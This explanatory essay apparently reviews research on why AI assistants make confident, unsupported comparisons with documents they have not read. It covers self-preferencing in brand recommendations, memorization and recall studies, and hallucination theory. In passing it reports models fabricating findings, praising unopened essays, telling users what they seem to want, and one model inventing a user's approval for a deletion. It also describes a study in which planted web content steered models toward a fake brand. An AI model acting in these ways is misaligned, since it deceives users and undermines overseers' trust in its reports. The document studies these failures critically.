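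When asked to recommend an AI assistant, Anthropic's models named Claude in 92% of their answers, while other companies' models named it in 15%. Claude's merits are the same whichever model is answering, so it's hard to believe that the picks reflect only evidence about the products. But the bias didn't extend to everything a company sells. Google's models recommended Google search and the Chrome browser less often than other companies' models did.

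### Invented brands

It is often unclear how much a model has learned about a real brand. Researchers can avoid this problem by inventing a brand, since no model can have learned anything about its quality.

For *Incumbent Advantage*, Chu and Hou (2026) created 36 fictional skincare brands, discarding names that made a model produce specific product knowledge. They gave the products in each category identical ingredients, concentrations, volumes, prices, ratings and numbers of reviews. According to Parikh's summary, the well-known brands still came out ahead. Since the evidence in the context was equal, the preference must come from the names or from what the model associates with them. That could be partly sensible, because a known company has a track record and an unknown one doesn't. But an assistant would mislead people if it presented this preference as a finding about the products.

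Models can also rank an invented brand first when text in their context supports it. In *One Polluted Page Is Enough* (2026), researchers planted a fake brand in the web content supplied to 12 models. On average, the models recommended it 43% of the time and ranked it first 24% of the time. These rankings were based on false information in the context, which is a different failure from ranking a product on no information at all.

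### Why agreement between runs proves little

When six models name the same five drills 240 times, their answers may reflect information about drills, but the agreement doesn't establish this, because a program that sorted brands alphabetically would also give the same answer every time.

Blumer, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs*, found that models had stable preferences among invented cities, about which no evidence exists. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash make up 199 city names, then asked five models to choose between two names at a time. They presented each pair in both orders and with 50 wordings of the question. The models tended to prefer shorter names and names with soft sounds. Gemini 2.5 Flash also consistently favored names that evoked mythology over names based on medieval trades.

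The wording of the question also affected the choice. When asked which city it "would put first", Gemini overwhelmingly chose the one that came first in the alphabet. With pairs of real first names, Claude Haiku 4.5 chose whichever name came first in the prompt 82% of the time. Since each pair appeared in both orders, swapping the names must have changed the winner for at least 64% of pairs.

Choosing a favorite name is a matter of taste, so a model that does so hasn't made a false claim. The experiment is relevant because an assistant that prefers the sound of "Osmery" to "Tarnfield" could pick Osmery a hundred times in a row when asked which company has the better notice.

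Asking an assistant the same question repeatedly can show that some of its rankings are wrong, but consistent answers don't show that a ranking is right. Suppose an assistant gets the same question 100 times and ranks Tarnfield's notice above Osmery's in 70 answers and below it in 30. At least 30 of the answers are wrong, whatever the notices contain. If all 100 answers agree, they could all be right or all be wrong.

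Researchers also mean different things by stability. *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) separates agreement between runs from consistency within a run. A run is inconsistent if, for example, it places A above B, B above C, and C above A. Of the three models tested on four datasets, Qwen was reliably the best on agreement between runs and the worst on consistency within a run, while LLaMA was the best on consistency. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026) notes that some studies of repeated brand requests measure how much the number of brands varies, while others measure how similar the wording of the answers is. Their results therefore can't be combined into one rate of agreement.

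### Surgeons, scholars and coauthors

Rankings of people carry an extra risk that the person may not exist. In *Accuracy and Bias in Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Recommendations for Oculoplastic Surgeons*, researchers asked ChatGPT, Microsoft Bing and Google Bard for eyelid surgeons in the 20 largest US cities. Up to 38% of the recommended surgeons either didn't exist or didn't practice in that city, and 36% of the doctors recommended as specialists in this surgery were not specialists in it. Those chatbots are several generations old, so the figures are out of date. But they show the advantage of checking names against a register, and the brand studies had no equivalent check.

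When chatbots recommend real people, their choices can also reflect visibility more than skill. *Bias and Inaccuracy in AI Chatbot Ophthalmologist Recommendations* found that between 50% and 58% of the eye doctors recommended by the same three products worked in academic medicine, compared with 17% nationally. Doctors at universities publish papers and have institutional web pages, so their names probably appear more often in the text that models draw on. *Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation* (2026) cites similar findings about physics, where models asked to identify top experts favored senior, highly cited researchers. Citations are some evidence of scientific standing, but they are very poor evidence of how well a doctor performs eyelid surgery.

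Most claims about coauthors can be checked against a record. *Remembering Unequally* (2025) asked models to list the "top coauthors" of named scholars and checked the answers against Google Scholar. In one reply, DeepSeek R1 gave 13 names and described them as "hypothetical examples". In another, it wrote that it couldn't provide verified coauthors without database access and suggested checking Google Scholar.

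In the second reply, the model clearly abstains. The first reply includes a warning, but the prompt asked for names separated by slashes, a format that suits a computer program. A program that extracted the names would keep those of 13 invented colleagues and lose the warning.

Requests for lists of a fixed length may make this worse. *Who Gets Recommended?* (2025) asked for exactly 50 real scholars in a field, each with a famous essay. A model with information on only 30 suitable scholars must either stop early or fill the other 20 places with people it has little information about. Users create the same problem on a smaller scale when they ask for a top ten.

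### Original ideas and superlatives

None of the studies above tests how an assistant answers, without searching, when a user asks whether an idea is original or whether an essay is among the best of its kind.

A model's claim that something has been done before may deserve trust even when its claim that something is new doesn't. The model can support the first claim by recalling a single example, but to support the second it would need a nearly complete memory of the field, including work published since its training data ended.

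A tester could measure this by taking ideas from papers published after a model's training data ended, removing the names, and asking the model whether each idea is new. All the ideas have already been published, so "yes, this is original" would always be false, and a model without a search tool should answer that it can't tell. The test would also need ideas from famous older papers, to check that the model recognizes precedents it has in memory.

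Superlatives are easier to test because the tester doesn't need to know which essays are good. Suppose a tester submits 100 essays in separate conversations, and the assistant places 60 of them in the top 10% of that group. Only 10 can belong there, so at least 50 of those placements are wrong.

### When the material covers only part of a question

The payroll company's assistant has only one of the two notices. *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, a pilot study from November 2026, is the closest test of that situation, although its questions aren't comparisons. Its author, Vahid Mohammadi, wrote five three-part questions about UK immigration, study abroad and job-hunting software. One asks whether a visa applicant must pay the health surcharge, whether healthcare is then free, and whether the applicant's family is covered.

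Mohammadi gave the models a short reference text that covered one, two or all three parts of a question. Each question had six versions of the text, which made 30 cases in total, with 50 covered parts and 40 uncovered ones. Many of the partial texts contained a trap. For example, one version of the healthcare text states that the applicant must pay the surcharge and that family members have the same entitlement as the applicant, but it doesn't state what the entitlement is. A model might easily conclude that healthcare is free for the whole family.

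The study ran every case five times on each of two small models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.1 8B, both well behind the current leaders. The plain prompt gave the model the role of an advisory assistant and included the reference text. A second version added an instruction to answer only from the text and to point out any part the text didn't cover.

| | Haiku 4.5, plain prompt | Haiku 4.5, added instruction | Llama 3.1 8B, plain prompt | Llama 3.1 8B, added instruction |
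|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncovered parts answered with an unsupported claim | 71% | 0% | 90% | 6% |
| Covered parts answered, with an unsupported claim added | 25% | 2% | 26% | 8% |
| Covered parts left unanswered | 0% | 0% | 1% | 7% |

With the plain prompt, both models filled most of the gaps. The second row may be closer to the unprompted remark about Tarnfield and Osmery. About a quarter of the answers to covered parts contained such an addition, and readers can't tell where the reference text ends and the addition begins.

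The added instruction nearly eliminated the gap-filling, which shows that the models could hold back. The high rates occurred when nobody had told the models how to use the material, and most people who paste a document into a chat don't give such instructions. The smaller model's caution also led it to leave 7% of the covered parts unanswered.

A comparison with Osmery's notice could be more or less reliable than those in this study. The study counts even true additions as unsupported, so 71% is probably too high an estimate of how many claims lack any good basis. But its users asked explicitly about each missing part, which gave the model a clear chance to notice the gap, and an assistant that brings up a competitor unprompted doesn't get that cue.

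The failures that remained after the instruction were subtler. The models mostly stopped adding facts but overstated the ones they were given. A statement that many job sites prohibit bots became "no", and "most programmes require 6.5" became a required score of 6.5. A model could overstate a comparison in the same way, turning "your notice has short sentences" into "your notice is clearer than most".

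The study is too small for its exact figures to mean much. With 30 cases, the 95% interval around Haiku's 71% runs from 55% to 86%. The rate also varied by topic, from 40% for a question about family members' rights to 97% for the one about job-hunting software. One person wrote the cases, the grading rules and the hand labels used to check the grading.

The grading caused the most trouble. Haiku 4.5 was the judge model, and Mohammadi checked it by labeling three samples of 30 parts each without seeing its labels. In the first sample, their labels matched on 28 parts. Both disagreements involved a correct answer with an extra claim attached, which the rules didn't yet cover. Mohammadi added a category for such answers, and agreement on the next sample fell to 18 of 30. Five of the 12 disagreements were Mohammadi's mistakes. Clearer rules raised agreement only to 20 of 30 in the third sample.

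Mohammadi then had a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, regrade the same answers. The share of Haiku's covered parts with an added claim rose from 25% to 56%, and Llama's rose from 26% to 41%. Haiku had handled ten percentage points more of the parts correctly than Llama under the first judge, but the two models were indistinguishable under the second.

The effect of the instruction held up much better. By the stronger judge's count, unsupported claims about uncovered parts fell from 85% to 2% for Haiku and from 93% to 9% for Llama. Disagreement between the judges can't explain drops that large, although both judges are Claude models and could make the same mistakes. The pilot is good evidence that instructions matter a great deal, but it doesn't reliably show which model is more careful.

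### What a benchmark would have to measure

A proper benchmark would give the model one document, name a second one, and vary how much the model could know about the second. The second document could be one included in the context, a famous text, a real but obscure one, or the work of an invented company. Answers about invented companies would be the easiest to grade, because any unqualified verdict on their documents is unsupported. For real documents outside the context, the tester would first have to ask detailed questions about the contents to find out whether the model can recall enough to support a comparison.

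The tester should also change the names while keeping the text the same. *The Popular Get More Popular* (2026) does this with product pages, presenting the same page under its true brand, a better-known brand, a less-known brand and an invented one, and recording how far the product moves in the ranking. Because the mismatch between a real brand and an invented product might affect the result, the study also uses a real product from the substitute brand where possible. A benchmark for documents could put Osmery's name on the payroll company's notice and see whether the verdict improves.

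Some prompts should ask for a comparison and others should ask only whether a document is any good, since the second kind shows how often the assistant brings in competitors unasked. The results should include both the share of comparisons that are unsupported and the share of answers that contain an unsupported comparison. If an assistant makes only one comparison in 100 answers and has no evidence for it, 100% of its comparisons are unsupported. If another assistant makes one comparison in each of 100 answers and has no evidence for 20 of them, the figure is only 20%, but its users get 20 times as many unsupported comparisons.

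The test would also need many comparisons that the model can support, or a model that declined every request would get a perfect score. People would have to check a large share of the grading by hand. Mohammadi tried a standard automatic measure of whether a source supports an answer, and it penalized even "I don't have that information", because the source didn't contain that sentence.

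## What can a model know about a source that is not in front of it?

A fair benchmark would have to allow for memory, because people compare things from memory all the time. A critic who calls a new novel slighter than *Middlemarch* probably hasn't reread it for the review, but readers accept the comparison because they assume the critic once read the book and remembers it reasonably well. For some books, a language model may be able to reproduce the words far more accurately than the critic could.

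### The case for comparing from memory

*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) reports how much of particular books researchers could extract from models anyone can download. Meta's Llama 3 and later versions had memorized about ten times as much of some books as the researchers' worst-case estimate. The heavily memorized books included works by Lewis Carroll and F. Scott Fitzgerald, and by J. K. Rowling and J. R. R. Tolkien, whose books are still in copyright. The researchers reconstructed a highly memorized book by giving a model a single passage from it and letting the model continue.

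Suppose the payroll company's owner asks whether the privacy notice uses plainer words than *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*. A model that has memorized the book effectively has both texts, so fetching a copy would add little.

Models also store many facts. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. By its measure, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored between 95% and 98% of them.

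How well a model remembers a text depends largely on how often the text appeared in its training data. *Speak, Memory* (2023) tested GPT-4 by removing a name from a passage of a book and asking the model to supply it. The researchers also took a ten-word string from each of ten random passages per book and counted how often the strings appeared in Google, Bing and two large text collections. GPT-4's accuracy on a book correlated with how often its text appeared on the web, and the researchers suspected that the book's popularity explained both. According to *Memorization* (2025), extra copies make memorization more likely even when developers remove duplicates from the training data.

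This argument applies to classics, bestsellers and famous speeches. It gives almost no support to a comparison with Osmery's notice, which probably appears on one website and which hardly anyone has quoted.

### Reputation without content

People write far more about some texts than they quote from them. A model trained on reviews, arguments and jokes about a book may learn the book's reputation well but hardly any of its sentences. It can report accurately that critics find the book difficult, but it can't judge whether a user's draft is clearer than the book.

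*Knowing Which, Not How Much* (Attia and Chudziak, 2026) cites work by Di Leo and colleagues in which models estimated political parties' positions from the parties' names alone. The estimates closely matched surveys of experts and agreed least with codings of the parties' manifestos. Expert surveys record what informed people think a party stands for, so the models seem to have reproduced the parties' reputations better than what the parties wrote, though manifesto codings also contain errors.

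A model can produce a convincing account of a text from its title alone. In *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper* (2026), Illingworth describes asking Claude to summarize a paper he had co-written about using poetry to discuss environmental change. Claude said the paper proved that poetry boosts memory by 27%. The study was based on workshops, did not look at memory and contained no such figure. Illingworth caught the error only because he had co-written the paper. He doesn't say whether Claude had the text, so it may have been a misreading.

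A model may fail to recall a fact even when it has stored it. Calderon and colleagues counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it after reading the Wikipedia passage that leads up to it. They counted it as known only if the model could also answer four ordinary questions about it. Two of these were reversed, such as asking which band first played at a certain club instead of where the band first played. The leading models failed to recall between a quarter and a third of the facts without step-by-step reasoning, and 11% to 12% with it.

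Obscurity reduced recall much more than it reduced storage. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of the facts from the most-viewed fifth of the Wikipedia pages and 94.5% of those from the least-viewed fifth. Of the facts it had stored, it could directly recall 84.6% from the popular pages but only 63.3% from the obscure ones.

A request to compare the payroll company's notice with Osmery's includes Osmery's name but none of the wording of its notice, so it is more like the ordinary questions than the Wikipedia passages. The book-extraction results have the same limitation because the researchers gave the model real text to continue. A model that can recite a book when prompted with a passage from it may still recall little of it when a user mentions only the title.

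### Ordering parties that the models could not place

Attia and Chudziak ran the most direct test of comparison from memory. They asked seven models how much four Japanese and four South Korean political parties emphasized ten policy issues. The models had no search tool and did not see the manifestos. The correct answers came from the Manifesto Project, whose trained coders split each manifesto into short statements, assign each statement to a policy category and report each category's share of the total. These shares measure how much a party wrote about an issue, not which side it took.

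The researchers sorted the shares into four levels:

- under 1%: not a stated priority
- 1% to under 5%: minor emphasis
- 5% to under 10%: moderate emphasis
- 10% or more: major emphasis

They then asked about the same facts in two ways, in separate sessions. In placement questions, they named one party and asked for its level of emphasis on an issue. In ordering questions, they named all four of a country's parties and asked which emphasized the issue most and which least. They told the models to say so if not confident, and accepted "unknown" as an answer.

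The main results exclude one category, "economic goals". Coders use it only for economic statements that fit nowhere else, so a party with a detailed economic plan scores low on it. The models confidently labeled it a top priority for such parties, apparently because of its name.

| Task | Models correct | Best fixed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Name the party with the most emphasis | 58.1% | 22.2% |
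| Name the party with the least emphasis | 48.3% | 27.8% |
| Place one party at the exact level | 22.4% | 37.9% |
| Place one party within one level | 58.8% | 80.7% |

The last column shows the score for giving the same answer every time. A person who knew nothing about Asian politics and answered "not a stated priority" to every placement question would have been right 37.9% of the time, far more often than the models. On the ordering questions, the models did much better than any fixed answer.

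The two results are compatible because the placement errors were mostly overestimates. The models called an issue a moderate or core priority 72.2% of the time, when the true figure was 33.7%. Suppose four parties' true levels are 0, 1, 1 and 2, and a model gives them 1, 2, 2 and 3. All four levels are wrong, but the model still correctly identifies the highest and lowest parties.

To check for this pattern, the researchers ranked the parties by the levels each model had given them. In the 36 cases where those levels put a single party on top, it was the right party 52.8% of the time, though only 24.3% of the levels used in the rankings were correct. When the researchers asked the models for the ordering directly, the top party was right 60.0% of the time. With so few cases, the test could have missed a moderate difference between the two methods.

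The models might have failed at placement because they didn't understand the scale. To test this, Attia and Chudziak repeated the questions with the correct levels of all four parties in the prompt, and placement accuracy rose to 95.6%. This shows that the models could use the labels and that the scoring worked. The researchers acknowledge that it is weaker evidence that the models lacked the knowledge, because a model could have some sense of a party's level and still be unable to express it in four steps, and they didn't try a finer scale.

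The ordering result is also limited, because the models had to name only the parties that cared most and least about an issue, not rank all four. On the six issues where the parties really differed, the models correctly named the top party 69.6% of the time but the bottom party only 38.5% of the time. A random guess would be right 25% of the time.

The placement score counts declining to answer as a miss, which matters for one model, Claude Sonnet. It declined 54.2% of the placement questions and got 20.8% right, so it was correct on about 45% of the questions it answered. But it answered only 33 questions, and the best fixed answer might score differently on those. Across all seven models, leaving out refusals raises accuracy only to about 26%, still below the best fixed answer's score.

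### Rankings, scores and margins

If these results carry over to other subjects, an assistant may have good grounds for naming the best of several well-known products but no grounds for scoring it 8.5 out of 10. A claim that one remembered thing is better than another deserves more trust than a claim about how much better it is.

Attia and Chudziak suggest that models learn orderings because people write them down. Journalists often describe one party as keener on welfare than its rivals, but they rarely report what percentage of its manifesto concerns welfare. The explanation is plausible, though the researchers didn't examine any training data. It also implies that models can do this only if somebody has written the comparison down. Attia and Chudziak chose large, well-known parties because a pilot had shown that the models' knowledge of minor ones was thin and unreliable. Osmery's privacy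 notices are very little known, so models' knowledge of them is probably unreliable too.

Comparing a user's draft with a published book is probably harder than comparing two published books. Nobody has written about how the draft compares with other works, so the model has no ordering to recall. It has to judge the draft by reading it, judge the book from memory, and put both on the same scale. That is closer to the placement task that the models failed.

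Overrating remembered books would also do more harm when a model compares one with a draft than when it compares two remembered books. If it overrates both books by the same amount, their order doesn't change, but if it overrates one book and judges the draft accurately, the book gets an unfair advantage every time. No study here has tested this, and a model could just as well overrate the draft.

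Models can make mistakes when comparing quantities that people do write down, even when the models have the numbers. In *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut* (2025), Lehmann, Lee and colleagues asked ten models for figures such as river lengths and city populations, and separately asked which of two rivers was longer or which of two cities was bigger. The ranking implied by a model's own figures was consistently more accurate than its direct comparison.

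Lehmann and colleagues found three influences on the direct comparisons: which item the question mentioned first, which was more famous, and which was more closely associated with words such as "longest". To separate these from real knowledge, they built a set of questions in which each cue pointed to the right answer exactly half the time, independently of the others. They then compared accuracy with and without the cue's help:

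risk ratio = (accuracy when the cue points to the right answer) ÷ (accuracy when it points to the wrong one)

A ratio of 1 means the cue makes no difference. Mention order had the strongest effect. One small model had a ratio of almost 2, so it was nearly twice as likely to be right when the larger item was in the position the model was biased toward. The ratios for fame were about 1.1 to 1.25, so a model that got 50% of the questions right when fame was misleading would get roughly 55% to 63% right when fame helped.

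The largest models in the study relied more on their own figures, especially when those figures were accurate, and writing out the reasoning first helped models of every size. All ten models were small by current standards, so today's leading models probably do much better at comparing rivers. But a model comparing two privacy notices has no stored number to use, so fame and word order may influence its answer more.

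### Signals for familiar names

Comparing from memory would be safer if models could reliably detect whether they remembered enough. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for this ability inside small models from Google's Gemma 2 family. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many separate signals, or features, some of which respond to something recognizable. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs, and counted an item as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong.

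One feature responded to known items of all four kinds, such as the film *12 Angry Men* and the song "Yellow Submarine". Another responded to unknown or invented ones, such as "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine".

The researchers then changed the strength of these features to see whether they affected the answers. When they strengthened the "unknown" feature, the smaller model declined nearly all of 100 questions about unknown items and even declined to answer about a famous basketball player. Removing that feature greatly reduced refusals. Strengthening the "known" feature reduced refusals only slightly, but it led the model to invent facts about a made-up player, Wilson Brown, when it would otherwise have declined to answer.

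The features influenced the model's answers, but the model reported its own knowledge poorly. When Ferrando and colleagues asked whether it was sure it knew a given player, film, city or song, it favored "yes" even for unknown ones.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), published on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, describes a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. As discussed earlier, a familiar name such as Michael Jordan suppresses the model's default reply of "I don't know". Without the user-assistant conversation format, the model completed a sentence about the invented Michael Batkin by stating that he plays pickleball. The format itself activated a group of "can't answer" features, and post-training appears to have created this default.

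When the researchers strengthened the "known answer" features, the model assigned Batkin a seemingly random sport. When they weakened those features for Jordan, it sometimes gave replies such as "Underspecified". But strengthening the "unknown name" features was not enough to make it decline the Jordan question, and most of the effects required changes much larger than the features' normal activity. The researchers concluded they had found only part of the mechanism.

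In the example closest to an unread document, the model was asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. It recognized him and answered as if it also knew his papers, naming a famous paper he did not write. It declined to answer the same question about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher. Karpathy's name had weakly activated the "known answer" features, and when the researchers suppressed those features strongly enough, the model declined the question about Karpathy too.

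### Recognition is not knowledge

A follow-up study, *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026), measured the gap between recognition and knowledge. It tested four small Polish models on famous, obscure and invented athletes, cities, writers and musicians. Before a model began its answer, simple measurements of its internal activity separated famous names from invented ones with a score of 0.95 or higher for every model and every kind of name, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They separated famous names from real but obscure ones about as well, so the models weren't merely reacting to odd spellings.

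Reliable answers were much rarer. Brzezinka asked each model five times about each of 42 famous athletes and counted an athlete only if all five answers were correct. From the smallest model to the largest, the counts were 0, 2, 10 and 19. A more lenient grader, which allowed harmless omissions and answers cut off by the length limit, raised them to 6, 16, 24 and 33. Even the smallest model's activity clearly showed which athletes were famous, but the model often invented achievements for them.

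Brzezinka also looked for a signal that would show which answers about famous athletes were right, and the results were inconsistent. One classifier reached 0.93 on the largest model, but only nine of its 42 athletes were in the group with wrong answers, and Brzezinka treats the result as suggestive.

The models almost never used the familiarity signal to decline or hedge. Across 2,520 answers about athletes, they declined twice and hedged once. Of the questions, 1,680 concerned obscure or invented athletes, and the models directly answered at least 1,677 of these. Both refusals came from the largest model. The leading assistants decline far more often.

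Models may also answer some kinds of question whether or not they recognize the name. *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (2026) proposes that models store some relations as a simple general rule that turns a name into an answer. Such a rule produces an answer for any name, including an invented one. When a relation depends on separate facts about each item, the model may be more likely to detect that it lacks the relevant fact.

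None of these studies asked a model to judge a document, so applying their findings to Tarnfield and Osmery requires an inference. There is some reason to expect a similar mechanism, because Ferrando and colleagues' features worked for films and songs, which are works with titles, and Brzezinka's signal carried over well from one kind of name to another.

If the mechanism is similar, documents may be a harder case than people. "Osmery's privacy notice" has no name of its own, so the model may recognize the company and treat the notice as familiar too. The model may also answer "How clear is it?" from a general rule, such as that any large company's notice is long and legalistic.

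### Anthropic's false-premise test

Anthropic tests for a related gap by asking about things that don't exist, such as made-up concepts, fictional theories and research nobody carried out. Its April 2026 system card for Mythos Preview describes asking the model directly whether each thing exists, and also asking indirect questions that assume it does, such as how people typically apply it.

Anthropic tests whether a model that rejects an invented theory when asked directly will still explain how to apply it when the user assumes it is real. For this test, Anthropic counts such inconsistency as dishonest because the model is "saying what the user seems to want rather than what it believes". Mythos Preview was the most consistent of the Claude models tested. The results can't be compared with those in earlier cards because Anthropic made the test much harder after earlier models had nearly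 mastered the old version.

The test is well designed for finding knowledge that a model has but doesn't use. A model that accepted the invented theory both times might simply have been fooled, but one that rejected it when asked directly could evidently produce the right answer, so ignorance is a poor explanation for its wrong answer.

A model can reject an invented theory when asked directly but accept it when asked indirectly, and one innocent explanation is chance. Suppose the model rejects invented theories 90% of the time however the question is worded, and each answer is independent of the other. It will still reject the theory in the direct question and accept it in the indirect one for about 9 theories in 100 (0.9 × 0.1). Asking each question several times would show whether the wording matters.

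Asking a model directly whether a theory exists can also hint at the answer. People seldom ask this unless they have doubts, so a model could learn to reply "no" without knowing anything about the theory. A tester can check for this by including real but obscure theories, because a model that relied on the wording would say those don't exist either.

The same method would work for comparisons. A tester could ask the assistant whether it knows what Osmery's notice tells customers about deleting their data, and in a separate conversation ask whether the payroll company's notice explains deletion more clearly than Osmery's. An assistant that answers "no" to the first question and then says which notice is clearer has contradicted itself. Osmery's notice is real, unlike an invented theory, and the false assumption is that the assistant knows what it says.

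### Lies or errors?

People disagree about whether a confident claim about an unread source is "dishonest", as Anthropic calls it. Some consider it a lie because the model had the information that it couldn't read the source and left that out. Others consider it an error in which the model fills a gap with likely text and nothing inside the model marks that text as false.

The false-premise test is the best behavioral evidence that some of these claims are lies, because it shows a model contradicting an answer that it can give correctly. The work on features also found that models contain information about unfamiliar names, which can control whether they decline to answer. Models can also be dishonest in a more ordinary way, by stating things they believe to be false when pressured. MASK, a benchmark in Anthropic's card, measures this, and none of the results suggest that models are immune.

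People who suspect lying also point out that the invented answers tend to please. ChatGPT praised essays it hadn't opened, and Fable 5.1 made up a user's approval for a deletion that required it. This is weaker evidence of lying than it looks, because a model that merely continues the conversation with likely text would also produce what the user seems to want. Somebody who asks about Osmery's notice, for example, wants a description of a privacy notice, and such a model will produce one.

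The Karpathy example is the strongest evidence for the view that these comparisons are errors. The features that normally signal a known answer were active when the model had no correct answer to give. Its internal state misrepresented what it knew, which is different from concealing a known truth. The example comes from one old model and one prompt, but Brzezinka's results also show that a model can be strongly familiar with a subject while its facts about that subject are unreliable.

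Some contradictions may have an innocent explanation. In the recall study, Calderon and colleagues found that a model may produce a fact when asked a question one way but not when the question is reversed. Rewording a question without reversing it made no significant difference, however, so this doesn't explain every inconsistency.

A signal that researchers can read in a model's activity may also play no part in its answer. The forum post *Abstention geometry: knowledge and behaviour are dissociable* makes this point about truthfulness and answerability. The objection applies to Brzezinka, who only measured the models' activity, but it is weak against Ferrando and colleagues, who changed the features and saw the refusals change.

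Anthropic's scores suggest that making things up and lying under pressure are at least partly separate. Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 tied with Mythos Preview for the best honesty rate on MASK, but on the prompts with missing tools, both invented results more than twice as often as Mythos Preview. If invented results were mostly lies of the kind MASK detects, models with equal MASK scores should not differ so much. The comparison is rough because Anthropic selected the tool prompts for difficulty.

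For comparisons from memory, "error" fits the evidence better than "concealment." Researchers have found signals for whether a name is familiar to a model, but no reliable signal for whether the model remembers a text well enough to judge it. A model without such a signal can't be concealing what the signal would show. When an assistant calls the payroll company's notice clearer than Osmery's, it has probably mistaken familiarity with the company for knowledge of the notice.

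When a model claims to have read a file that nobody attached, the claim is harder to excuse, because the model can check the conversation in its context instead of judging its own memory. It may still have failed to notice that the file was missing. This may have happened with GPT-5.1, which answered questions about missing images more accurately when it wasn't told that they were missing. If a model wrote in its reasoning that it couldn't open the file and then described it anyway, that would be much better evidence of a lie than the false description alone.

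Developers need to know whether these claims are errors or lies because the two call for different fixes. Better recall and better detection of gaps in knowledge should reduce the claims if most are errors, but if many are lies, a more capable model could become better at hiding them. Greater knowledge is not enough by itself, since Mythos 5 did worse than Mythos Preview.

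## Why does training produce these claims?

Each stage of an assistant's training could teach it to compare things with sources it hasn't read. Experiments show that some stages make models less likely to indicate that information is missing, while other explanations are plausible but untested. No experiment appears to have traced an unsupported comparison to a particular stage, so most of the evidence comes from studies of math problems, trivia questions and invented citations.

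### Learning the verdict without the reading

Pretraining teaches a model to predict what people write. People who write that one book is livelier than another have usually read both, but they rarely say so, and the training text therefore contains many comparisons with little record of the reading behind them. A model could learn that an assessment of a privacy notice often includes a comparison with a competitor's, without learning that the writer has to read the competitor's notice first.

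The same habit would explain why models write "among the strongest I have seen", a phrase they can reproduce without the experience it implies.

This explanation is a hypothesis that nobody appears to have tested, although a test would need only small models. A researcher could train two of them on the same reviews, but add quotations from both works before every comparison in one model's copy. If that model made fewer comparisons than the other with works its prompt didn't quote, that would support the hypothesis.

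### Why predicting text produces false statements

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at OpenAI and Georgia Tech, gives the best-developed theory of invented facts. The paper proves that pretraining can lead a model to make false statements even if every sentence in its training data is true. It extends a result from *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023), which did not cover prompts or "I don't know" as an answer.

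The proof links two tasks. In one, the model generates a statement. In the other, it sees a plausible statement and has to classify it as valid or not. Half of the statements in this second task are valid ones drawn from the same source as the training data, and half are falsehoods picked at random. Any language model can do the second task, because it assigns a probability to every statement. Kalai and colleagues treat the model as accepting a statement if that probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible false statements. They show that:

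error rate ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

The error rate is the share of generated statements that are false, and |V| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, measures poor calibration as the gap between the total probability the model gives to the statements it accepts and the share of real text those statements make up.

The factor of 2 comes from how the classification task is built. Each false statement makes up 1/(2|E|) of that task. If the model wrongly accepts one, it must generate it with a probability above 1/|E|, which is at least twice the statement's share of the task.

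The model can also make the opposite mistake and reject valid statements. If it is well calibrated, it gives the statements it rejects about the same total probability as they have in real text. When there are few valid statements, they can account for only a little of that probability, so the rest goes to false ones.

A question about somebody's birthday has 364 wrong answers and two acceptable ones, the right date and "I don't know". If a perfectly calibrated model misclassifies 20% of statements about birthdays, at least 39% of its answers must be wrong (2 × 20%, minus 2/364).

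The formula is informative only when there are many more wrong answers than right ones and δ is small. Pretraining tends to keep δ small, because a model that was systematically over- or underconfident at the threshold could improve its predictions by correcting this. Later training can increase δ, so the result doesn't show that a finished assistant must make things up. Kalai and colleagues note that a program could avoid all such errors by answering from a fixed database and otherwise replying "I don't know".

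Pretrained models are most likely to get facts wrong when those facts appear only once in the training data. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, the theory predicts that a pretrained model will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The number of months Osmery keeps customer records probably appears only once too, so a pretrained model would likely invent it.

The theory is less helpful for the verdict that one notice is "clearer" than another. If the only possible answers are "clearer" and "less clear", one is right and one is wrong, so |V|/|E| is 1 and the formula guarantees nothing. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the version published in *Nature*, includes a separate result for multiple-choice questions. With two options, the error rate is at least the lowest misclassification rate that any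 model of the same type could achieve. But this result describes the limits of a type of model, not what happens when a capable model lacks the document.

### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Post-training could teach the model to say "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues argue that it often doesn't because developers compare models on benchmarks that give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention. On such a test, guessing can raise a model's score but not lower it.

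A penalty for errors changes this. Suppose a correct answer scores 1, abstaining scores 0 and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t), where t is a number from 0 up to, but not including, 1. If the model has a probability p of being right, its expected score for answering is:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

The result is positive only when p, the model's chance of being right, is greater than t. The highest-scoring strategy is therefore to answer when p is above t and abstain otherwise.

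Suppose the assistant has a 55% chance of being right that the payroll company's notice is clearer than Tarnfield's. This is slightly better than a coin toss because the assistant can see that the payroll company's notice is well written. If it has the same, independent chance of being right about Osmery's, then its claim that the notice is clearer than both has about a 30% chance of being right (0.55 × 0.55).

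| t | Cost of a wrong answer | Expected score for "clearer than Tarnfield's" | Expected score for "clearer than both" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.10 | −0.40 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.80 | −1.80 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.50 | −6.00 |

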